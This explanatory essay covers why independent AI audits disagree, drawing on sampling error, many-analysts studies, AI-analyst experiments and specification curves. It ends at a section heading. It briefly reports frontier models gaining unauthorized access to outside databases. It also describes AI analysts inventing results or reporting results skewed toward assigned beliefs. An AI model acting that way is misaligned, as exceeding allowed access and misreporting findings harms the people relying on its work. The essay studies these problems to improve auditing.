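# When independent auditors reach opposite conclusions about the same AI system

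## What an AI audit is and how it reaches a verdict

An AI audit examines a system against a stated question or criterion and reports a finding. The question may be narrow (does this hiring tool recommend women as often as men?) or broad (is this chatbot safe enough to sell?). The practice is older than the current generation of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) recounts that American Airlines extended its flight-booking program to other airlines in the 1980s, and an audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of any search, even when they were longer or more expensive.

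The verdict is the conclusion an auditor draws from the measurements, such as pass or fail, or biased or unbiased. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal modelled on financial auditing, distinguishes audits from risk assessments by whether they must reach a verdict. A risk assessment can end with an open-ended list of concerns, ranked by priority, while an audit has to determine an outcome so that a regulator or customer can act on it. But if the limit is 5%, for example, an auditor who measures 4.9% will pass the system and one who measures 5.1% will fail it, so they will seem to contradict each other flatly even though their measurements are nearly the same.

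Two competent auditors can examine the same system and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. An audit involves many decisions that are not settled by the question it sets out to answer, and auditors can reasonably make them differently.

### Who carries out audits

Company staff test their own models before release. Outside firms audit for a fee. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for instance, requires an independent bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion. Some academics also audit AI systems. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release. *Frontier AI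 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests found safety problems, which the developers dealt with before release.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits* reserves the word "audit" for examinations with formal access to the system, but concedes that the literature widely cites journalists' investigations as model audits. The wider usage is better for studying disagreements between auditors, because the reporters who started the COMPAS dispute had no inside access.

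An independent auditor examines an AI system that it neither built nor sells. When the company that built the system examines it, the result is a developer's analysis. The developer's staff can see the relevant material, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government document, judged internal evaluations to be more mature than independent ones at the time. It also warned that companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. According to Brundage and colleagues, a safety team facing a launch date may have to narrow its scope or sign off early. Outsiders don't face that pressure, but they often know too little about the system to judge its risks.

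Independence removes one motive for a slanted finding, but independent auditors may still rely on different kinds of evidence. One may run the tests directly, while another may check documents and test results that the developer's staff supplied. The second approach is cheaper on a large job but has a greater risk of rubber-stamping.

Outside audits of frontier models (those at or near the best current performance) matter more in 2026 than before, partly because models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, notes. Legislators have responded. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor's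 report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, a judgment on which two careful auditors could easily differ. California will bar unregistered auditors from conducting audits covered by its new law from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

AI companies have also taken steps toward outside review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would make outside reviews compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Krywko found in September 2026 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. So more decisions will depend on audit verdicts while auditors remain free to use different methods to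 reach them.

### The chain from question to verdict

Suppose a clinic wants to buy a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines and asks an auditor whether it is safe. The verdict depends on seven things, each of which leaves room for choice.

1. The question. "Safe" could mean safe for an ordinary patient, or safe even when someone is trying to extract dangerous advice.
2. The system version and settings. The auditor can test the bare model or the finished product, with its filters switched on.
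3. The cases tested. These might be real questions from patients, or questions that the auditor wrote to probe weak spots.
4. The measure. One auditor counts every harmful answer equally. Another weights them, so that a fatal dose counts for more than a missing warning.
5. The analysis. Say that 8 of 200 prompts draw harmful answers and 50 draw no answer at all. With the blanks counted as harmless the rate is 4%. With the blanks left out it is 8 in 150, or 5.3%.
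6. The threshold. The limit might be 5% or 1%, and the auditor may or may not demand a margin for sampling luck.
7. The explanation. The chatbot may give a harmful answer because it misread the question, or because it understood and ignored its instructions. A clinic might forgive the one and refuse to buy on account of the other.

An analytic choice is any decision between the question and the verdict that a competent auditor could reasonably have made differently. One example is how to treat blank answers. A silent chatbot harms nobody, but its silence is also no evidence of what it would have advised, so either treatment is reasonable. With a 5% limit, the two treatments give opposite verdicts on the same data. Even if each of the six links after the question offered only two reasonable options, there would be 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 routes from the question to a verdict. Many of these routes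 would agree, but there is no guarantee that all of them would.

Real audits involve the same choices, including which version of the system to test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Two auditors who test a month apart may have tested different systems with the same name. Less obvious settings can matter too. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied only the identity of the user presented to the model. Krywko reports that when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, so they probably wouldn't change most verdicts, but they could change the verdict on a system close to its limit.

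The measure an audit uses is a known weak point. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend. In the COMPAS dispute, the analysts' conclusions depended largely on which measure of fairness they used.

Two METR reports on Anthropic from November 2026 show that auditors can be unsure whether a system has crossed a threshold or how to explain the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a broader study of how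 much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

### Two auditors and 200 prompts

Two auditors can also reach opposite verdicts using the same method. Suppose the clinic's contract allows at most 5% harmful answers, and two auditors each try 200 prompts. The first finds 6 harmful answers (3%) and passes the chatbot. The second finds 13 (6.5%) and fails it.

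Each auditor saw only a sample of the questions that patients might ask. Another 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different count, and this luck of the draw is called sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size. For the difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from an independent random sample of $n$ prompts, the formula is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200} + \frac{0.065 \times 0.935}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

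or about 2.1 percentage points. The gap between the auditors is 3.5 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a ratio, z, of about 1.65, and by the usual convention z has to reach 1.96 before statisticians treat a gap as more than luck. If both auditors were sampling from the same underlying rate, a gap at least this wide would turn up roughly one time in ten. The verdicts oppose each other, but the measurements are statistically compatible.

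Neither auditor's sample was large enough on its own to show with much confidence whether the chatbot's rate of harmful answers was above or below the 5% limit. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a sample reasonably well. By a standard method (Wilson's), the first auditor's interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, and the second's from about 3.8% to 10.8%, so both include the limit. Pooling the samples gives 19 harmful answers in 400, or 4.75%, and an interval from 3.1% to 7.3%, which also includes the limit.

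Sampling error is mostly a problem for systems near the limit. If the true rate is 4.75% and both auditors follow identical procedures, each has about a 65% chance of finding 10 or fewer harmful answers and passing the chatbot, so they will reach opposite verdicts about 46% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, they will do so less than 1% of the time.

Larger samples help. Had each auditor tried 2,000 prompts and found the same percentages, the standard error would have been about 0.67 points and the gap more than five times that. Luck would no longer be a believable explanation, and the clinic would have to look for another one. (All of this assumes independent prompts. Two hundred rewordings of ten basic questions carry much less information than 200 separate questions, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula suggests.)

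The verdict also depends on how auditors apply the threshold. Both auditors compared their raw percentage with the 5% limit. Under a stricter rule that passed the chatbot only if the whole confidence interval lay below 5%, both would have failed it. Under a more lenient rule that failed it only if the whole interval lay above 5%, both would have passed it. The choice of rule depends on whether patients or the seller should bear the risk of uncertainty, which more data cannot settle.

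### Four situations behind opposite verdicts

One auditor reported 3% and the other 6.5%, but these figures alone don't show whether anything went wrong or what it was. There are four possible explanations for the difference.

One of the auditors may have made an error. Perhaps a faulty script recorded some of the 13 harmful answers twice. An error is something the auditor who made it would correct on seeing it, and correcting the count may end the disagreement.

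The auditors may disagree by chance, as in the calculation above. The chatbot's underlying rate of harmful answers is either within the limit or over it, so one of the two verdicts is false, but the auditor who reached it did nothing wrong. The way to resolve the disagreement is to test the chatbot on more prompts.

The auditors may have measured different things and called both "safety". If the first used ordinary patients' questions and the second used prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguards, then 3% and 6.5% can both be correct. More testing will make each figure more precise, but it won't resolve the difference between them. The clinic needs to decide which kind of safety it was asking about.

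Or the auditors may have asked the same question but reached opposite verdicts because they made different, defensible choices. Suppose that 4 of the second auditor's 13 harmful answers recommended a dose above the one on the label but within what doctors sometimes prescribe. An auditor who counts them gets 6.5% and fails the chatbot. One who leaves them out gets 9 in 200, or 4.5%, and passes it. A pharmacist could defend either reading, and a bigger sample would not show which is right.

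These can occur together, and how clearly they can be told apart depends on how precisely the criterion is written. The contract did not say that any dose above the label counts as harmful, so leaving out those four answers was a choice. If it had said so, the omission would have been an error. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* asks for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. NTIA adds that auditors should disclose their scope and method, especially where benchmarks vary, because readers cannot compare audits without this information.

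## How much analysts differ when they are given the same data

The clinic's two auditors each drew their own 200 prompts, so their conclusions could have differed by chance alone. In a many-analysts study, the organizers give separate teams the same data and the same question, let each team choose its own method, and compare the answers. Because every team works from the same sample, any differences between their answers must come from analytic choices or mistakes rather than sampling error.

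### Red cards in football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Twenty-nine teams, totalling 61 analysts, completed the project. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. For each of 146,028 player-referee pairs, the teams could see how many matches the two had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

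Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to get more red cards, and nine did not. Of the 406 possible pairs of teams, 180 (44%) disagree, which is close to the rate at which the clinic's two auditors disagree when the chatbot is just under the limit.

The organizers expressed all the results as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, or 31% higher odds for the darkest-skinned players.

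A large part of an analysis like this is deciding which variables, called covariates, to hold constant. For instance, defenders may get more red cards than strikers, so a team might compare players only with others in the same position. All 29 teams allowed for the number of matches, but they otherwise used 21 different combinations of covariates, and player position was the only one that more than half of them included. They also chose different statistical models and disagreed about how to handle the same players and referees appearing repeatedly in the data. This matters because repeated observations of the same people give less information than observations of different people, just as 200 rewordings of ten questions give less than 200 separate questions.

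While comparing results, a team leader noticed that some teams' results might be nonsignificant because those teams had controlled for league and club. The data recorded each player's club only at the time of collection, but many players had changed clubs during their careers, so the teams argued over whether the adjustment was defensible. The organizers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to submit.

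Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that weak analysts explained the split. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the rest, and the estimates varied about as much in both groups. Teams also rated one another's methods before seeing any results. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for the better-rated methods and 1.28 for the others. The team leaders' initial beliefs did not predict their results either (correlation 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.49), though 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate influence.

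The teams disagreed less than the count of 20 against 9 suggests. Seven of the nine teams without a significant result still estimated an odds ratio above 1, and no team found a significant effect in the other direction. Two teams both estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but only one reported an effect, because its confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 1.57 while the other team's, from 0.77 to 2.13, included 1.

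### Brain scans, finance and immigration

Teams in other fields have split in much the same way. In a 2020 study by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams processed the scans identically. On five of the hypotheses, between about a fifth and two-fifths of the teams reported a significant effect. Many of the teams' statistical maps, from before they applied a cut-off for what counted as activity, were much more alike than their conclusions. As with the two estimates of 1.28, some of the disagreement appeared only when teams had to give a yes-or-no answer.

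In a study published in 2024, Albert Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams the same records of trading on a futures exchange. They named the spread between the teams' results the "nonstandard error", by analogy with the standard error, and found it sizeable. It shrank as the teams received feedback from peers and revised their work. But feedback doesn't always lead teams to agree. The red-card teams also read comments on their methods and had a chance to change them, and they still split 20 to 9. Where feedback does narrow the spread, the teams may have corrected mistakes or just moved toward the most popular method.

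The immigration study gives the least reason to hope that comparing methods will explain a disagreement. Nate Breznau and colleagues reported in 2022 on 73 teams that used the same survey data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programs. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, by Borjas and Breznau, reports that the teams fitted 1,253 models, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organizers coded every analytic decision they could identify in the teams' work, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variance in the results unexplained. Small steps that nobody recorded may have mattered, or the decisions may have mattered mainly in combination.

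### A hundred published findings

Many-analysts studies could exaggerate disagreement if their organizers choose questions on which methods are unusually unsettled. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, of which 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

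The 74% figure is less reassuring if all the analysts have to agree. Every reanalyst upheld the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of them did so for 80. If each reanalyst had independently agreed with probability 0.74, all five would have agreed about $0.74^5 \approx 22\%$ of the time. Unanimous agreement was more common than that because some claims survive almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend heavily on who analyzes the data.

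The analysts agreed less on the numbers than on the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted results to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, and counted a reanalysis as matching if it came within 0.05 of the original. Only 34% matched, rising to 57% when the margin was widened to 0.20. How much a result can change without changing the verdict depends on how far it is from the threshold. This probably explains both the pattern here and the opposite one among the brain-scan teams, who agreed more on the maps than on the verdicts.

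Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, where researchers record what happens without controlling it. Nearly half of the experimental claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. The organizers treat this as a hypothesis to test further, but it makes sense, because experimenters settle by design many questions that observational researchers have to settle later with covariates.

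Some features of the project could have made agreement look higher than it really is. The analysts had the original paper, which may have anchored their choices, and the organizers had already dropped papers whose results they could not reproduce by the published method. Other features could have made agreement look lower. Analysts may enjoy finding something new, and every claim began as a statistically significant published result. Results published partly because they are large tend to shrink when re-examined, and the average effect did fall, from 0.73 to 0.49.

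Findings may depend less on analysts' choices in at least one area of medicine. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, used AI agents to reproduce 20 papers based on a US cancer registry and then rerun the analyses with alternative choices. The agents flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings (9.5%) as open to a major change. Experts checked ten of the flagged cases and concluded that nine did not show a major change under a defensible alternative, while the tenth needed more review. But many of these papers count cases and deaths, which involves fewer choices than estimating discrimination. The agents also changed only one choice at a time in the main test, so they could have missed conclusions that change only when several choices are varied together.

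### Whether the teams were answering the same question

In 2021, the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich raised the main objection to the red-card study. They argued that the organizers had asked an unclear question, and that the teams got different results largely because they interpreted it differently.

The question can be read literally, as being only about whether dark-skinned players get more red cards per match. An analyst who reads it this way should leave out covariates such as position. It can also be read as a question about discrimination, that is, whether referees treat two otherwise similar players differently because of their skin tone. An analyst who reads it that way has to hold constant the player's position and anything else that legitimately affects red cards. If dark-skinned players were more often defenders, and defenders of every skin tone got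 more red cards, the literal analysis would find a gap, the discrimination analysis might find none, and both would be right. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, some teams instead wanted to build the model that best predicted red cards and see whether skin tone was part of it. A few treated the project as a chance to try unorthodox techniques.

If this is correct, the red-card results reflect the instructions analysts received more than the analysts themselves. To test this, Auspurg and Brüderl chose the discrimination question, listed the analytic choices they considered reasonable, and ran all 486 combinations. All the estimates were above 1, and the median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams, though two extreme estimates near 2.9 inflate the latter figure. Among ten original teams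 that Auspurg and Brüderl identified as clearly asking about discrimination, the standard deviation was 0.10.

This is good evidence that an unclear question widened the spread of the estimates, but it doesn't show that clarifying the question would have made the verdicts agree. Of the 486 estimates, 68% were statistically significant, compared with 69% among the original teams. Two analysts who each picked a specification at random from the list would disagree about significance roughly 44% of the time, because the effect is so close to the threshold that small changes move it across.

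The exercise has other limits, some of which Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge. Two people decided which choices were reasonable, and a program that works through their list will not make the coding mistakes or unexpected decisions that separate teams make. Most of the 29 team reports were too vague to sort by question, so Auspurg and Brüderl could not directly measure how much of the original spread came from different readings of the question.

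One reply is that questions outside the experiment are vague too. Auspurg and Brüderl partly accept this, since many published papers never define their target quantity, meaning exactly what the analysis is supposed to estimate. But they think the experiment overstated the problem, because a normal paper at least indicates what kind of question it addresses, and strict peer review would have stopped some of the stranger analyses. They don't object to the method itself, and LMU Munich's *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* describes their later recommendations for getting more out of it. For auditing, the reply is strong. "Is this chatbot safe?" is much vaguer than the question about red cards, and a clinic that gets two opposite verdicts has the same problem whether the auditors disagreed about the evidence or about what it was evidence for. Still, the objection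 suggests a cheaper remedy, which is to write a better question before hiring anyone.

Auspurg and Brüderl also warned that the data did not record the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch. They calculated that an unrecorded factor of this sort would need only a modest link with skin tone and a small one with red cards to make the effect nonsignificant. All 486 specifications would share that flaw, and auditors who work from the same incomplete records can likewise agree and still be wrong.

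### AI analysts with a fixed target

Human teams are expensive, and organizers can't easily change one thing about them while keeping everything else the same, as they can with AI analysts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran language models as independent analysts 4,946 times on three datasets: the red cards, a randomized trial of AI assistance in programming, and a long-running survey of American voters. They paired each of four models with each of five sets of instructions. Each analyst received a hypothesis and a target quantity fixed in advance, which for the red cards was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. A separate AI reviewer read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong target quantity. It accepted 3,303 runs, or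 67%.

The accepted runs still disagreed, and on the voter survey they differed even about the direction of the effect. A fixed target quantity therefore does not guarantee agreement, which counts against the strongest version of the objection to the red-card study. This doesn't refute the objection, because the word "adjusted" doesn't specify what to adjust for, and analysts who adjust for different things may be measuring different effects. Some of the disagreement could also come from poor work that the reviewer failed to catch.

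Bertran and colleagues also gave AI analysts the written method of one human red-card team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason to. The analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's result. This was a single case, but it suggests that a detailed written method can keep analysts in close agreement, even when specifying only the target quantity would let them differ widely.

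In the study, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most partisan instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. The most partisan instructions went beyond ordinary bias. They told the analyst to search exhaustively for favourable results, maximize the evidence for the hypothesis by whatever means, and keep quiet about the purpose of the exercise. The AI reviewer rejected 57% of the runs under those instructions, compared with 21% under the sceptical ones. Screening out the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so some of the partisan analyses looked sound enough to pass.

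Milder framing had a much smaller effect. Analysts told that the hypothesis was probably true supported it only modestly more often than those told that it was probably false. On this evidence, a client who tells an auditor "we're fairly confident that the system is fair" may do little harm, but one who asks the auditor to find the analysis that proves it may do more.

### Whether analysts' beliefs change what they find

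The evidence is mixed on whether human analysts' prior beliefs predict their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the work of 158 researchers in 71 teams from the immigration experiment. The experiment's organizers had asked participants for their views on immigration policy before they began. Borjas and Breznau's earlier working paper reported that teams of pro-immigration researchers estimated more positive effects of immigration on support for social programs, while anti-immigration teams estimated more negative ones. Teams with strong views in either direction had also used methods that their peers rated lower. In the red-card study, by contrast, initial beliefs did not significantly predict results, and the organizers learned little from peer ratings.

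In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl later reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the association with ideology depended on a coding error. The error had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. Four of the 71 teams could change the result because the anti-immigration side of the comparison was small. Fewer than one in ten participants wanted stricter immigration laws, according to an account of the study in City Journal. Until someone settles the matter, this result from human teams is weak support for the claim that ideology shapes findings.

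Experimenters also can't assign political views to researchers at random. Researchers who favour immigration may differ from those who oppose it in their training or usual methods, and better coding would not remove this difficulty.

An experimenter can assign a prior belief to a language model. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) did this for four disputed questions: the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, 20 AI analysts received a short paragraph stating one belief, and another 20 received one stating the opposing belief. Both groups had the same data, language model, budget and instruction to analyse rigorously, and no analyst was told to reach a particular result. Each analyst fitted ten statistical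 models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

On all four questions, analysts tended to report results in the direction of their assigned beliefs. On immigration, those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects, and those with anti-immigration beliefs negative ones.

Miao and colleagues had logged every model, so they could see when the two sides' results diverged. The results were almost identical in the first round, and the gap grew gradually as the analysts reacted to what they had found. In one pair of runs, both analysts saw a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration analyst took it as evidence for the effect. The pro-immigration analyst suspected that it reflected other differences between countries, and decided to look at changes within each country instead. A statistician could defend either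 reaction. The two sides also tended to choose different measures of immigration. The number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, while the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for the pro-immigration analysts.

When the analysts chose one model to report, their choices were more in line with their beliefs than the average model from the final round, so selection added to the effect of exploration.

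In a second test, the experimenters shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reached opposing conclusions, although the gap between their average estimates fell from 0.020 to 0.008. Because there was no effect for a well-informed analyst to find, this gap must have come from how the analysts searched and chose.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above come from those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training examined 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and in 31 of them a majority found no major error. The reviewers read a structured summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as a published paper, but could not see the 99 models the analyst had passed over, so a pass does not show that the analyst chose the model for good reasons. The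 reviewers also agreed with one another only modestly, at 0.30 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The gap persisted in a version of the experiment that fixed the target quantity in advance, so different readings of the question cannot fully explain it here either.

Using 42 human teams from the immigration experiment, Miao and colleagues estimate the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams' results at 0.028, which makes the AI gap 72% as large. That percentage is only as reliable as the human estimate, which is in doubt because of the dispute over the coding error. The experimental result doesn't depend on this comparison, because the AI analysts were assigned their beliefs. The AI analysts were much more divided than the humans on the z statistic, the ratio that decides statistical significance, with a gap between the two sides of 5.7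 compared with 0.6.

These results seem to conflict with those of Bertran and colleagues, who found that belief alone made only a modest difference. The reason may be how much the analysts searched. Those in the immigration experiment had to fit 100 models before choosing one, and the gap had barely appeared after the first ten. Belief may have little effect on an analyst who runs one planned analysis, but more on one who keeps searching. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different models, questions and outcome measures.

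### From shared data to AI audits

AI auditors rarely start from the same data. They usually write or collect their own test cases, often at different times and on different versions of the system. Many-analysts studies exclude these sources of disagreement by design. Two auditors of a chatbot can therefore disagree for these reasons as well as for all the reasons the red-card teams did. However, the 44% disagreement rate among pairs of red-card teams doesn't predict the rate for audits, because it comes from one question whose answer was close to the threshold.

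Auditors also have an advantage that the football analysts lacked. An auditor can send a hiring tool the same application twice and change only the name, whereas nobody can replay a match with a player of a different skin tone. This makes some audits more like experiments, whose results held up better in the reanalysis of published findings. Other audits, such as ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, must rely on records of what happened to real people, so the auditor faces the same problem of choosing covariates as the red-card teams. The clinic's audit needs no covariates if it only compares a rate of harmful answers with a limit. The difficult choices there are which prompts to use and what to count as harmful, and the many-analysts studies provide little evidence of how far competent people would differ on those.

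The findings about credentials and peer ratings probably do apply to AI audits, if loosely. In the red-card study, neither would have reliably picked out one side, so a regulator with two opposite verdicts probably can't choose between them by comparing the auditors' qualifications or asking an expert which method looks sounder. Aczel and colleagues likewise saw no tendency for analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher to agree more with the original findings. Preregistration, in which analysts commit to a method before seeing the data, would stop an auditor from choosing whichever method gives the preferred verdict, but two auditors could still commit to different methods.

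The experiments with AI analysts apply most directly to auditors who have an AI agent do the analysis. The agent's instructions then become one of the analytic choices, and Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. A run in the immigration experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A company that disliked an audit of its system could therefore commission 100 reanalyses of the auditor's data for about $170 and publish only the most flattering one, leaving readers unaware of the other 99.

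## Specification curves and what they show about a verdict

Researchers guard against selective reporting with two closely related methods that show the results of every reasonable analysis. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the reasonable options for every analytic choice and reruns the analysis with each combination, called a specification. A specification curve plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each result marked underneath. Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 versions of the red-card analysis were a multiverse analysis.

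Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis under that name in 2016. They reanalyzed a study that linked women's fertility and relationship status to their political attitudes, preparing the data in different ways. Gelman, one of Steegen's co-authors, explains with Rohrer and Hullman in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that the aim was mainly criticism, to show that the original researchers could easily have reported something else. Other researchers have since used the method to argue that a finding is solid, which is more ambitious because it only works if readers accept the list of specifications.

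### Building a curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, demonstrated their method on an already disputed finding. A 2014 study had claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people find them less threatening and take fewer precautions. Critics published four replies proposing other analyses in which the effect disappeared.

The analyst starts by listing the decisions and the defensible options for each. A combination of options, called a specification, is included if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. For example, an analyst taking the logarithm of a count that is sometimes zero can first add 1 or 1.1, but including both would be redundant. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five main decisions in the hurricane study: which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity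 of a name, what to hold constant, which type of regression to use, and whether a feminine name should matter in all storms or mostly in the destructive ones. The options for these decisions produced 1,728 valid specifications.

The next step is to run every specification and plot the results. The top half of the plot shows each estimate as a dot, from lowest on the left to highest on the right. The bottom half has a row for every option, and the marks below each dot show which options produced it. If the marks for one option bunch together at one end, that option tends to push the result in that direction. The hurricane estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the sign the original study predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant.

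The agreement in sign among 1,704 of the 1,728 specifications is weaker evidence than it looks. All the specifications use the same storms and many are nearly identical, so if chance pushes one estimate up, it will probably push most of the others up too. The last step is therefore to test the whole set jointly. Simonsohn and colleagues randomly shuffled the names among the storms, which removed any real link between names and deaths and changed nothing else. They reran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeated this 500 times. In 425 of the 500 rounds, at least 37 specifications were significant, as many as in the real data, giving a joint p-value of 425/500 = 0.85. The real data therefore looked much like data with no effect in them. The lopsided count of signs was not especially unusual either (p = 0.16).

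The method can also support a finding. In a well-known field experiment, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés and randomly gave some of them distinctively Black names. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications. Résumés with Black names got fewer callbacks in all 90, and the difference was significant in 85, which almost never happened in the shuffled data (p < 0.002). The experiment had also suggested that applicants with Black names gained less from a better résumé. Support for this second finding depended on how the analysts summarized the curve, which is itself an analytic choice in the joint test. The p-value was 0.03 for the median estimate, 0.13 for the share of results with the predicted sign, and 0.16 for the share that were also significant.

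### A hiring tool with eight results

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who scores above a cutoff. The tool fails its audit if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. (US employment regulators use a similar rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule.) The auditors face three choices, each with two defensible options. They can use a cutoff of 70, which the seller recommends, or 60, which the employer has used in busy months. They can count incomplete applications as rejections or leave them out. They can count every application from a repeat applicant or only the latest.

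With a cutoff of 70, and with every application counted, the tool selects 18% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of 0.72. The full set of results, in order, is:

| Ratio | Cutoff | Incomplete applications | Repeat applications | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 70 | Counted | All | Fail |
| 0.74 | 70 | Counted | Latest only | Fail |
| 0.77 | 70 | Left out | All | Fail |
| 0.79 | 70 | Left out | Latest only | Fail |
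| 0.82 | 60 | Counted | All | Pass |
| 0.84 | 60 | Counted | Latest only | Pass |
| 0.87 | 60 | Left out | All | Pass |
| 0.89 | 60 | Left out | Latest only | Pass |

Leaving out incomplete applications raises the ratio by 0.05, and counting only the latest application raises it by 0.02. Neither choice ever changes the verdict, but changing the cutoff always does. If one auditor passes the tool and another fails it, they must have used different cutoffs, so they should argue about which cutoff to use.

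The auditors may be able to settle the cutoff by asking the employer. If the employer will use 70, the tool fails, and the results at 60 don't apply. If the cutoff will vary with the number of vacancies, they should report that the tool passes at 60 and fails at 70.

Reporting that half of the specifications pass would be much less useful, because that share depends on which specifications the auditors list. If they added a cutoff of 50 and all four new ratios were above 0.80, 8 of 12 specifications would pass, even though the tool hadn't changed. Rohrer and colleagues discuss the "illusion of probability", in which readers mistakenly assume that the most frequent results in a multiverse are the most likely to be right.

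The joint test needs adjustment too. If the auditors shuffled the applicants' recorded sex and recalculated the eight ratios many times, they would learn whether the tool treats women and men differently at all. But the audit rule allows some difference, so in a large enough sample, a ratio of 0.89 would be clearly different from 1 and still pass. The auditors need to test each ratio against 0.80, which requires sampling errors that the table doesn't give.

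### One model, many fairness scores

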